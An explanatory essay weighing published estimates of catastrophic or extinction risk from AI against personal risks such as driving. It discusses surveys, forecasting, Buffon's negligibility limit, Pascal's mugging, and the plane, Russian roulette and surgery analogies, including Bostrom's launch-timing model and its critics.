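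Small changes in wording have large effects on the answers. In the latest round, the researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the year was 2098. The survey team can't fully explain the 56-year gap. AI Impacts also concedes that nobody knows how much of each answer is about literal extinction.

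The most awkward wording effect is that mentioning personal risks, such as lightning strikes or car crashes, may change a listener's estimate of the catastrophe being compared with them. Researchers led by Ezra Karger gave some people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who got the ordinary question, roughly the difference between 5 percent and 1 in 20 million. AI Impacts replies that only one study has found the effect and that the lower estimates may be no more accurate.

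Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same question to people who had come to a talk at Harvard. Their mean answer was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent for the AI researchers of 2023. Individual estimates differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01 percent for Yann LeCun to 99.9 percent for Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports a September 2026 interview with Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. He said that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, but also that nobody knows how to estimate it.

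A survey of this kind is good evidence about opinion. It shows that worry about AI is not limited to a few eccentrics, and that the median answer rose between two rounds that used the same question. It is much weaker evidence about the risk itself, because publishing papers on machine learning does not make someone good at forecasting catastrophes.

### What forecasters add

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) describe a months-long tournament on existential risk that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. The participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. They had to try to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent, and the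 middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent, and three-quarters of them gave 1 percent or less.

Whether the car-crash comparison works depends on which group's forecast is used. A 3 percent risk spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100 is about 385 micromorts a year, between three and four times the American road risk of 106. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent is only 49 micromorts a year, less than half the road risk, so anyone who trusts them should conclude that driving is the greater danger, at least if extinction from AI is the only catastrophe considered.

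The institute's newer forecasts specify the scale of deaths, which makes them easier to convert into an individual risk. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of the institute's expert panel from May and June 2026. Experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the world's people die within five years. If AI progress is slow up to 2030, the median expert put this chance at 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If progress is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks, the median estimates were 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100.

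Such a catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity, so a 5 percent chance of it means an individual risk of at least 0.5 percent by 2050. An American's risk of dying on the road over the same 24 and a half years is about 0.26 percent. The median expert's answer for the rapid case therefore implies that AI is more dangerous than driving, even if the catastrophe kills only a tenth of humanity. In the slow case, the minimum individual risk is 0.1 percent, and AI is the greater danger only if the average catastrophe kills more than about a quarter of humanity. People disagree about personal risk partly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve, and new evidence on that arrives every month.

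Such figures can still be misread. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, an article about the panel, the institute corrected a report that had seemed to give a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030. Panelists had actually estimated what share of the panel would *say* in 2030 that progress had been rapid, and their average estimate was 23 percent. An expert could expect a quarter of her colleagues to say so and still think it almost impossible that most would.

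### Should governments use such numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to generalise from similar past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing resembles extinction by AI closely enough. The second is to deduce the probability from a trusted model, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones, but no comparable theory covers the future of AI. The third is to offer her own judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a guess. They accept that companies and private people may find such guesses useful. But they think governments owe people a justification for restricting what they do, for example by limiting the release of AI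 models, and that a guess doesn't provide one.

They also argue that we can't tell from a good track record whose guesses to trust. They compare two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never reports a chance below 1 percent. They calculate that showing she is the worse forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. That is true when rare events are a small part of the record, but a test made up only of rare events would need far fewer forecasts. Someone who gives a 1 percent chance to each of 500 unrelated events should see about five of them happen. If none does, she is almost certainly overstating the chances. Their stronger argument is that no such test can show whether skill at forecasting floods and coups carries over to extinction.

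Their explanation for high estimates is also plausible. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to go into the field, and people who fear catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting it. Neither group gets much evidence that could correct its views. This is a reason to lower the estimates, but it doesn't tell us by how much.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, points out that officials who refuse to use numbers still have to use words such as "negligible" or "unlikely", which people understand very differently. Its example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On 15 December 2021, when an article in Foreign Policy argued that Russia would probably not attack, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34 percent. Their estimate rose to 45 percent by late January and 70 percent on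 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. The numbers showed how opinion was moving, which conflicting headlines did not. But countries have invaded each other many times before, so this kind of success only modestly supports forecasts of extinction.

The reply's better point is that Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice depends on a judgment about an unprecedented event, because they believe that restricting AI would make catastrophe more likely. If the risk can't be estimated, nobody can be confident that a policy raises it. A government still has to choose a policy without being sure of the outcome, even if it chooses to leave things as they are.

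A sensible decision may not require a precise probability. A researcher commenting on the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus suggests first deciding how high the probability would have to be to change the decision, and then asking whether the true one is likely to be higher. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1 percent chance of building, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive would be enough to justify urgent research and precautions. That seems right for measures that require little sacrifice. A government that wants to forbid something valuable needs to know much more, including whether the ban would work, and Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a justification is strongest in such cases.

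Their argument barely applies to a person who uses the analogy to think about her own life, since they object only to its public use. It also doesn't apply to every catastrophe. Pandemics, for example, have killed more than a tenth of humanity before, so there are at least a few past cases to count.

### Buffon's healthy man

Even if everyone agreed on the probability of a catastrophe, it might be so small that a sensible person would treat it as zero. The French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, proposed a limit in his *Essai d'arithmétique morale* (1777), based on a personal health risk. By the mortality tables of his time, a man of 56 had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying within the next day, yet healthy men of that age did not worry about dying that day. Buffon concluded that anyone could treat a chance of 1 in 10,000 or less as zero.

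Buffon wanted the rule partly to solve a puzzle about gambling. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each result adds $1 to the expected winnings, because the prize doubles whenever the chance halves. The expected winnings are therefore infinite, yet nobody would pay much to play. Under Buffon's rule, a first head after the thirteenth toss is too unlikely to count (the chance of it coming on the fourteenth is 1 in 16,384), so the game is worth $13.

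The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli approved of Buffon's method but thought his limit was too high. He wrote to Buffon that some of the men of 56 who would die that day were already ill, and that those men were afraid. A healthy man's risk was lower, so the limit should be nearer 1 in 100,000. The Marquis de Condorcet later used a similar argument from mortality and arrived at 1 in 144,768.

A more serious difficulty is that the answer depends on the period over which the risk is measured. A man with a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each day has a 3.6 percent chance of dying within a year and about a 31 percent chance within ten years, even if his daily risk never rises. If he dismissed the risk each day as negligible, he would never write a will. An American's risk of dying on the roads is above Buffon's limit of 1 in 10,000 over a whole year, at 1 in 9,395, but below it over eleven months,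 at about 1 in 10,250. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 per century for existential catastrophe is far above the limit, but the same risk over a single day is roughly 1 in 200,000, which is far below it.

It is sensible to choose the period over which a risk is measured to suit the decision. A man deciding whether to go for a walk can ignore his chance of dying before he gets home, but a will covers all the years until he changes it. Efforts to prevent a catastrophe also take years and protect people for years, so the chance per day is the wrong one to use. Over these longer periods, most published estimates of the chance of catastrophe are too high for Buffon's objection to apply. But this reply gives up the idea of a fixed limit below which a risk can be ignored however one describes it.

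### Pascal's mugging

More recent philosophers who want a limit usually have in mind a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named Pascal's mugging in 2007. Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue in 2009. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic the next day to repay him with 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will deliver is 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him and the promise is worth 100 happy days in expectation, so he must hand over the wallet if he follows expected value. If he thinks the promise is even less likely to be kept, the mugger can make up for it by offering more days.

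The obvious response is to ignore chances that are small enough. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton defends this by arguing that each person lives only once. Following expected value tends to work out well over many repeated bets, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win one at odds like the mugger's. Monton thinks people may set their own limits and puts his at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of tossing 51 heads in a row. In *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), Nicholas Smith argues that we can reasonably demand only limited precision of a decision, just as a carpenter works to a tolerance because nobody can build a table exactly one metre long. He thinks a rational person may therefore ignore outcomes below some probability, which can vary with the decision.

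In the thesis *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), Petra Kosonen shows that simple rules for ignoring very small probabilities give different answers depending on how finely one describes the possible outcomes. In a free lottery with a quadrillion tickets and a different prize for each, every individual outcome may be improbable enough to ignore, although the player is certain to win something. Better rules avoid this problem, but she argues that people who follow them can still make a series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off.

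Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2024), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every way of treating very small probabilities has a consequence that is hard to accept. Imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. She may swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent, then swap again, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap looks like an excellent deal, but after 50,000 of them she has almost no chance of living another day. She must either accept this result, refuse some swap that offers a vast gain for a minute extra risk, or deny that a series of improvements is an improvement overall. Under Buffon's limit, she would accept 9,205 swaps and refuse the next, although it differs from the others only in bringing her chance of getting the extra years just below 1 in 10,000.

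Hayden Wilkinson prefers to accept the gamble. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that people who reject tiny chances of enormous gains must turn down attractive trades of this kind, and that their choices may depend on events they cannot affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt. These are serious problems for ignoring tiny chances, but it is still hard to believe that Pascal should hand over his wallet, and it is reasonable to remain unsure which conclusion is worse.

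### The chance of catastrophe and the chance of preventing it

Most disputes about catastrophe don't involve odds as small as the mugger's. The table compares some of the chances in this debate with the limits that Buffon and Monton proposed.

| Event | Chance | Above Buffon's limit? | Above Monton's limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 (superforecasters' median) | 1 in 263 | yes | yes |
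| An American dies on the road within a year | 1 in 9,395 | barely | yes |
| An American dies on one car trip | 1 in 3.5 million | no | yes |
| One of 10,000 equal contributors prevents extinction | 1 in 10 million | no | yes |
| One vote decides a US presidential election | 1 in 60 million | no | yes |
| The mugger keeps his promise | 1 in 10 quadrillion | no | no |

Even the sceptical estimate in the top row is nearly 40 times Buffon's limit of 1 in 10,000, and uncertainty about the estimate does not easily bring it below that limit. Someone who gives only a 1 percent weight to the view that the risk is 1 percent must put the overall risk at 1 in 10,000 at least. To get below the limit, she must be more than 99 percent sure that this view is wrong, which is hard because the evidence is poor.

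The chance that one person's work prevents the catastrophe is below Buffon's limit, unlike the chance of the catastrophe itself, so Kosonen treats the two separately. A critic who dismisses extinction as too unlikely to bother with is probably wrong, but has a better case for dismissing one person's chance of preventing it. Under Monton's lower limit, that case fails too.

There are also reasons to doubt that Buffon's limit should apply to single acts. A driver who applied it to each trip would never wear a seat belt, because no one trip is dangerous enough to count, yet the risk adds up over years of driving. Small contributions from many people add up too. Kosonen imagines a set of defence systems that could each fire at an approaching asteroid. Each has a tiny chance of hitting it, but together they would probably succeed. If every operator ignores her own tiny chance, nobody fires and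 everyone dies. Similarly, the 10,000 people in the earlier example together lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 1,000, which is above Buffon's limit, and that is the probability a government faces when it decides whether to fund them all.

The effect of a rule for ignoring small probabilities also depends on its wording. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1 percent and one person's work would lower it by one ten-millionth. A rule that ignores unlikely *outcomes* still lets her count that small improvement in full, because the chance of extinction is close to 1 percent whether she acts or not. Her work would count for nothing only under a rule that ignores *differences* she is unlikely to make. Monton's argument from living only once could support either rule, because she will almost certainly never see any result from her work.

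### Is insurance a misleading model?

In an online debate about small chances, one writer asked whether it was irrational for a healthy 30-year-old, with less than a 0.1 percent chance of dying, to buy cheap life insurance. Someone objected that an insurer pools millions of customers, whereas humanity can go extinct only once. But this objection doesn't apply to the customer, who can also die only once and still has to decide whether to pay for protection against something that probably won't happen.

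The objector's second argument was better. Losing one's last dollar hurts more than losing a spare one, so it makes sense to give up a little spare money to avoid ruin. A household with $200,000 and a 0.1 percent chance of losing $190,000 of it has an expected loss of $190. If each halving of its wealth is equally bad, the household should pay up to about $600 for insurance, three times the expected loss. This reasoning does not apply to saving lives, since the thousandth life saved matters as much as the first. The objector concluded that saving one person for certain is better than an act with a 99.9 percent chance of achieving nothing.

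He was right that much of insurance's appeal comes from the diminishing value of money, so the premiums people pay don't show how much they should spend to save lives. But his conclusion doesn't follow. If every life counts equally, a 0.1 percent chance of saving 2,000 people would save two lives in expectation, which is better than saving one for certain. To prefer the certain rescue, he would have to say either that extra lives matter less, which he denied, or that small probabilities should get less than their full weight, which is the question in dispute.

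Another participant replied that people can make many attempts to reduce a risk. A thousand independent projects, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success, have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. That should reassure a donor who fears achieving nothing, if the projects really are independent. If they all rest on the same mistaken idea about where the danger lies, they will probably all fail.

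## Is the danger like an unsafe flight or like risky surgery?

Besides insurance, people compare AI to an unsafe flight and to risky surgery, and these two comparisons lead to opposite conclusions. Someone who hears that a plane has a 10 percent chance of crashing will refuse to board, but someone with a fatal heart condition may gladly accept an operation that kills one patient in ten. The odds are the same, so the choice of comparison largely determines the conclusion. Many people who want to stop or delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) prefer the comparison with the plane or with Russian roulette, while Nick Bostrom prefers the one with surgery.

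### A plane that its engineers distrust

The plane comparison spread in 2023 along with a claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI. Sundin (2023) reports in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that Tristan Harris made this claim the main argument of a popular talk. The physicist Max Tegmark repeated it in Time, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari cited the same survey in the New York Times. In the plane version, the question is whether you would fly if half the engineers who built the aircraft gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing.

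Sundin objects that the "half" was 81 of the 162 people who answered that question, out of 4,271 contacted for the survey. He also objects that nobody knew how to build superintelligence, so asking AI researchers about its dangers was like asking the Wright brothers in 1903 about the risks of flying in a jumbo jet. This is a good reason to distrust the figure of 10 percent, but it doesn't make boarding more sensible, because passengers shouldn't feel safer when they learn that the engineers have no blueprint.

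The comparison came up again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Coxon's post had drawn more than 110 million views. It said that people inside a laboratory can use "10 percent" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but that almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from "a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor".

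Axios then asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe. This version partly avoids Sundin's objection because it is about aircraft that don't exist yet.

The plane, the drug and the reactor differ in what people gain by taking the risk and whether they agreed to it. A 10 percent risk of death is 100,000 micromorts, worth about $1 million at the rate economists use for small risks and probably more for a risk this large. No ordinary trip is worth that much, and a passenger can take another flight or stay at home. Whether a drug justifies the risk depends on the disease. A headache pill that killed a tenth of its users would be unacceptable, but a patient with months to live might reasonably take a cancer drug that dangerous.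 The reactor endangers neighbours who may never have agreed to it and may not use its electricity.

Even a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing may be the safest option if it is the last flight out of a city under bombardment. The usual version of the comparison persuades people because they assume that staying on the ground is safe.

The flight comparison also understates one of the critics' own complaints, which is that nobody can opt out of a superintelligence that kills everyone. Passengers can choose not to board a plane, so a closer comparison would be an airline that put all of humanity on board without asking.

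### From the revolver to the operating table

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) rejects another popular comparison, Russian roulette. It cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who spoke at a UN media roundtable in Geneva in 2024, and Hunt and Yampolskiy's 2023 essay "Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette". With one bullet in six chambers, a player has a 16.7 percent chance of dying, gains nothing by surviving, and would be perfectly safe putting the gun down. If superintelligence were like that, even a tiny risk would be too much.

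Bostrom argues that forgoing superintelligence isn't safe either, because everyone alive today will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and superintelligence might cure nearly all of those diseases and reverse ageing. In reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI critics Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Bostrom says one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

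So he compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without bypass surgery she can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. Surgery carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but if it succeeds she gains many healthy years. Whether she should have the operation, and when, depends on how much longer she would live, how much better her life would be, and whether a more skilful surgeon might soon be available.

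The surgery comparison makes the alternative look worse than it is for most people. The patient has months to live, while the average person in Bostrom's calculations has 40 years. A closer comparison is a healthy woman of 33 who will probably die of heart disease in her seventies. She might want an operation eventually, but she would first ask whether surgeons were getting better at it.

### How a 97 percent risk can pass the test

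Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He estimates that without it, people would live another 40 years on average, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that constant rate, people would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

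Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching gives each person an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, and this is more than 40 if

*x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 percent*

If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. Bostrom also varies the quality of life. If life after a successful launch were twice as good, the limits would rise to 98.6 and 66.7 percent.

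Rearranging the same formula gives how long survivors would have to live for the risk of the plane or the revolver to be worth taking. The first two rows of the table are new calculations.

| Years of life if all goes well | Highest risk of death that still raises life expectancy |
|---|---|
| 44.4 | 10 percent (the plane) |
| 48 | 16.7 percent (Russian roulette) |
| 60 | 33.3 percent |
| 1,400 | 97.1 percent |

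By this standard, a person with 40 years left should play Russian roulette if surviving would give them more than eight extra years. Most people would surely refuse. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately, because they value the years they already expect more than extra years far in the future. Life expectancy counts all years equally, so a gamble that raises it can still be a bad one.

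### How long to wait for a better surgeon

A patient can also postpone an operation. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people keep dying of ordinary causes. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the extra safety outweighs the chance of dying before the launch.

Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5 percent), *m₁* the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which research shrinks the risk. For a fall of 10 percent a year, *r* is about 0.105. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

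*(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)*

If the risk is already lower than this, it is best under the model to launch immediately. The table gives some of the paper's waiting times and the risk levels, calculated from the formula, at which waiting should end under the model.

| Yearly fall in risk | Stops waiting at | Initial risk 5 percent | Initial risk 20 percent | Initial risk 50 percent | Initial risk 80 percent |
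|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 69 percent | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10 percent | 19 percent | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50 percent | 3.4 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 percent | 1 percent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes little sense if progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls anyway, or if it is very slow, because people die in the meantime for little reduction in risk. When the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch in the model is when the risk is still 19 percent, slightly higher than in a round of Russian roulette, because the benefit of success is so large.

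The answers also depend on what people value. With an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately. If people discount future years at 3 percent, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching immediately is again best, and if extra years are worth less to people who already have many, it is best to wait 4.4 years.

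The assumed death rate of 2.5 percent a year is a more serious problem. In a population of eight billion, it would mean 200 million deaths a year, but the paper's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent. The model spreads the risk of death evenly over life, whereas most people die old, so its death rate for the first years of waiting is about three times too high.

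If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, using a death rate of 0.8 percent in the formula gives a wait of about 20 years instead of 9, and a risk at launch of about 6 percent instead of 19. The best wait is between 9 and 20 years, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. The correction makes a much stronger case for waiting, though the danger is still more like surgery than roulette.

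Bostrom's more elaborate models separate the time before anyone can build such a system from the time between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after researchers have the finished system to study. In these models, the best course is often to move quickly to that point and then pause for months or a few years, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If safety research progresses fastest at some other time, the best course changes.

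Bostrom also warns that a pause could come too early, push the work into secret military programmes or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a ban with no end date, though he notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. So they disagree with him less about whether to operate than about how dangerous the operation is now and how much waiting would help.

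The paper explicitly adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now, and leaves later generations for another analysis. It also sets aside unusual possibilities such as digital minds with moral status. It treats the launch date as something someone can choose, although nobody controls it. It concludes that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

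Such qualifications are easily lost. Marginal Revolution's February 2026 blog post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* reproduced only the abstract, which opens with the surgery comparison and mentions the focus on people now alive but not the disclaimer about policy. The paper's wording also varies between versions. In the version on Bostrom's website, it "becomes clear" that people can expect longer lives if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In his forum version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), this only "becomes plausible", which is easier to defend.

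### Nobody has asked the patient

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, which humanity has not given. One reader of the forum version complained that it leaves the timing of the operation to a planner who ignores what the patient wants. Bostrom replied that a patient who makes the final decision can still use an analysis of the options, and that we can study the consequences of a choice without saying who should make it. He added that the real decision will probably come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate.

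That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the comparison with surgery still fails. Even if a patient has good reason to accept an operation, a surgeon who performs it without asking commits assault. People who compare AI to Russian roulette may object less to the odds than to someone else imposing the risk on them.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who credits Bostrom as a major influence on his thinking about AI, says Bostrom's paper never mentions consent and calls the omission shockingly elitist. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban and is probably too much to ask, but he wants at least the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

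Majority support would give the decision some legitimacy, but the decision still would not be much like surgery, because most of the patients in a ward can't consent on behalf of the rest. The disagreement would also be predictable, since Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have less to lose from an early launch. Suppose that success would add 20 years to everyone's life. A woman of 80 with eight years left gains from a launch at any risk below 71 percent, while a boy of ten with 70 years left gains only below 22 percent. At a risk of 50 percent, she should want a launch and he should not, but the same decision would apply to both of them.

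Refusing also harms some people without their consent. If a majority votes to wait, the woman of 80 loses her chance of a longer life. Still, most people think that exposing someone to a new danger requires a stronger justification than leaving them with an existing one. Even for volunteers in medical trials, who do consent, David Resnik proposed a risk limit of 1 percent.

### What else people care about

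A heart patient who dies in surgery usually leaves a family behind. If superintelligence kills everyone, a mother loses her remaining years, her children die too, and nobody carries on anything she worked for. Several critics therefore object that the model counts only years and quality of life, when people also want their children to thrive and the world to continue.

Bostrom replies that concern for relatives works in both directions. A grandmother might accept a delay for the sake of her grandchildren, and they might accept more risk so that she lives to see the cure. He thinks the two roughly cancel out. He may be right about the best date for people who care only about how long each relative lives. But his reply doesn't address the belief that a single disaster ending every family is worse than the same number of deaths spread over a century. Bostrom says the wish for the world not to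 end belongs in a separate analysis, which he set aside and might never finish.

Häggström doubts that ordinary people would recognise the preferences in the model as their own. If you asked them how large a risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he expects they would usually dismiss the question rudely rather than accept a risk of 95 percent, or even 1 percent. He offers no survey to support this. If he is right, people might refuse because they don't believe they could live to 1,000, but a planner who overrode their refusal would still be acting paternalistically.

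Another reader found a problem in a footnote, where Bostrom suggests that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Suppose a launch is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. The average is 42 years per person, which is more than 40, so this plan passes the same test. Almost everyone would call it an atrocity. Yet it is better than a 97 percent chance that everyone dies, for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because some people would certainly survive to rebuild.

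Bostrom answered that he had never meant to call a 97 percent risk acceptable. The simple model only identifies when a launch raises life expectancy, and it ignores how fairly the years of life are shared. Killing people chosen by lottery would produce extremely unequal outcomes, which matters to egalitarians. He also thought that actively killing people might differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue.

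The reply about fairness is good, but anyone who makes it concedes that average life expectancy isn't enough to justify a launch. The distinction between killing and allowing death is weaker, because a company that releases a system it believes has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone is doing more than letting progress continue. The reader also noted that the problem extends beyond the simple model. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the waiting model still leads to a launch at 32 percent risk.

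The omission of future people drew the angriest criticism. One commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked human extinction for a faint hope of immortality. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth but thinks it may be part of a more plausible morality. He also argued that governments act more as if they serve their present citizens than everyone who might ever live.

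Häggström finds this kind of answer too convenient. He argues that a writer who publishes the case for speed now and leaves the case for caution to a future paper is responsible for that order, especially when policymakers may read only the first. The critics have a point about the paper's wording. Its final section begins by restating that it takes the perspective of people now alive, but then calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without repeating that qualification. A reader could easily take that as a general verdict.

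However, advocates of the personal-risk analogy can't easily dismiss an argument just because it counts only present lives, since many of them did the same when they appealed to their listeners' own survival. Bostrom's paper shows how those listeners could decide, as MacAskill had feared, that the personal benefits of AI are worth the danger.

### If the cure doesn't come

The 97 percent limit also depends on the assumption that everyone who survives the launch gets the cure. Suppose survivors have only a 10 percent chance of getting it and otherwise live the usual 40 years. A successful launch then gives them 176 years on average (10 percent of 1,400 plus 90 percent of 40), and the limit falls to 77 percent. With a 1 percent chance, the average is about 54 years and the limit is 25 percent. The argument therefore holds under considerable, but not extreme, doubt about the cure.

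People might also get the cure without superintelligence. If ordinary medical research had an even chance of giving everyone 1,400 years, refusing to launch would give people an expected 720 years, and the acceptable risk would fall to 49 percent. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. He says the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach if people could become safe both individually and collectively.

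The simple model also leaves out outcomes worse than death. One commenter imagined a small group using its control of superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another replied that slaves would have no economic use once machines did everything better, but that wouldn't protect people from rulers who enjoyed domination. Any serious chance of such an outcome lowers the acceptable risk, because the patient could survive the operation and be worse off than if she had died.

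### Choosing a comparison

These disputes suggest that any comparison with personal risk should match the real case on what happens if people refuse the risk, who agrees to it, who benefits if things go well, and whether waiting reduces the danger. The table applies these criteria to AI.

| Case | If people refuse | Who agrees to the risk | Who benefits | Does waiting help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
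| Unsafe flight | They travel another way or stay home | Each passenger | Each passenger | Yes, if engineers can repair the plane |
| Russian roulette | Nothing happens | The player | Nobody | There is no reason to play later either |
| Heart surgery | The patient soon dies | The patient | The patient | Only if a better surgeon arrives in time |
| Superintelligence | People age and die as they do now, and face other dangers | A few companies and governments, on everyone's behalf | Perhaps everyone, perhaps only a few | Probably, but nobody knows how much |

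None of the three comparisons matches superintelligence in every respect. Surgery is closest on the possible benefit, since success could save people who would otherwise die. The flight is closer on the time available, because most people can safely wait for repairs. None of the three matches on consent. An honest advocate who uses one should therefore say where it fails, and anyone who hears it should ask what happens if someone refuses the risk.

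The surgery comparison fits nuclear war poorly, because a war would not offer survivors a benefit such as a cure for aging. Russian roulette is a better comparison, but giving up the weapons may not be safe. Their defenders believe that they deter attack, so a country that disarmed alone might exchange one danger for another. A nuclear war would also kill people in countries that have no such weapons and never agreed to the risk. Waiting helps only if governments use the time to reduce the danger, because a yearly risk accumulates.

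A natural pandemic is even less like an operation, because nobody chooses it or gains from it. It is more like an illness that a patient can partly prevent, and the only question is how much prevention is worth. Risky research on pathogens does have a possible benefit to weigh, since it might produce a vaccine. But the people who live near the laboratory, and everyone else an escaped virus could reach, have not agreed to the experiment.

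Bostrom counts nuclear war and engineered pandemics among the risks of waiting for superintelligence, because it might help prevent them. He also warns that systems just short of superintelligence could help start a major war or give more people the ability to make biological weapons. These dangers therefore strengthen the case for a quick launch only if AI would reduce them more than it increased them along the way.
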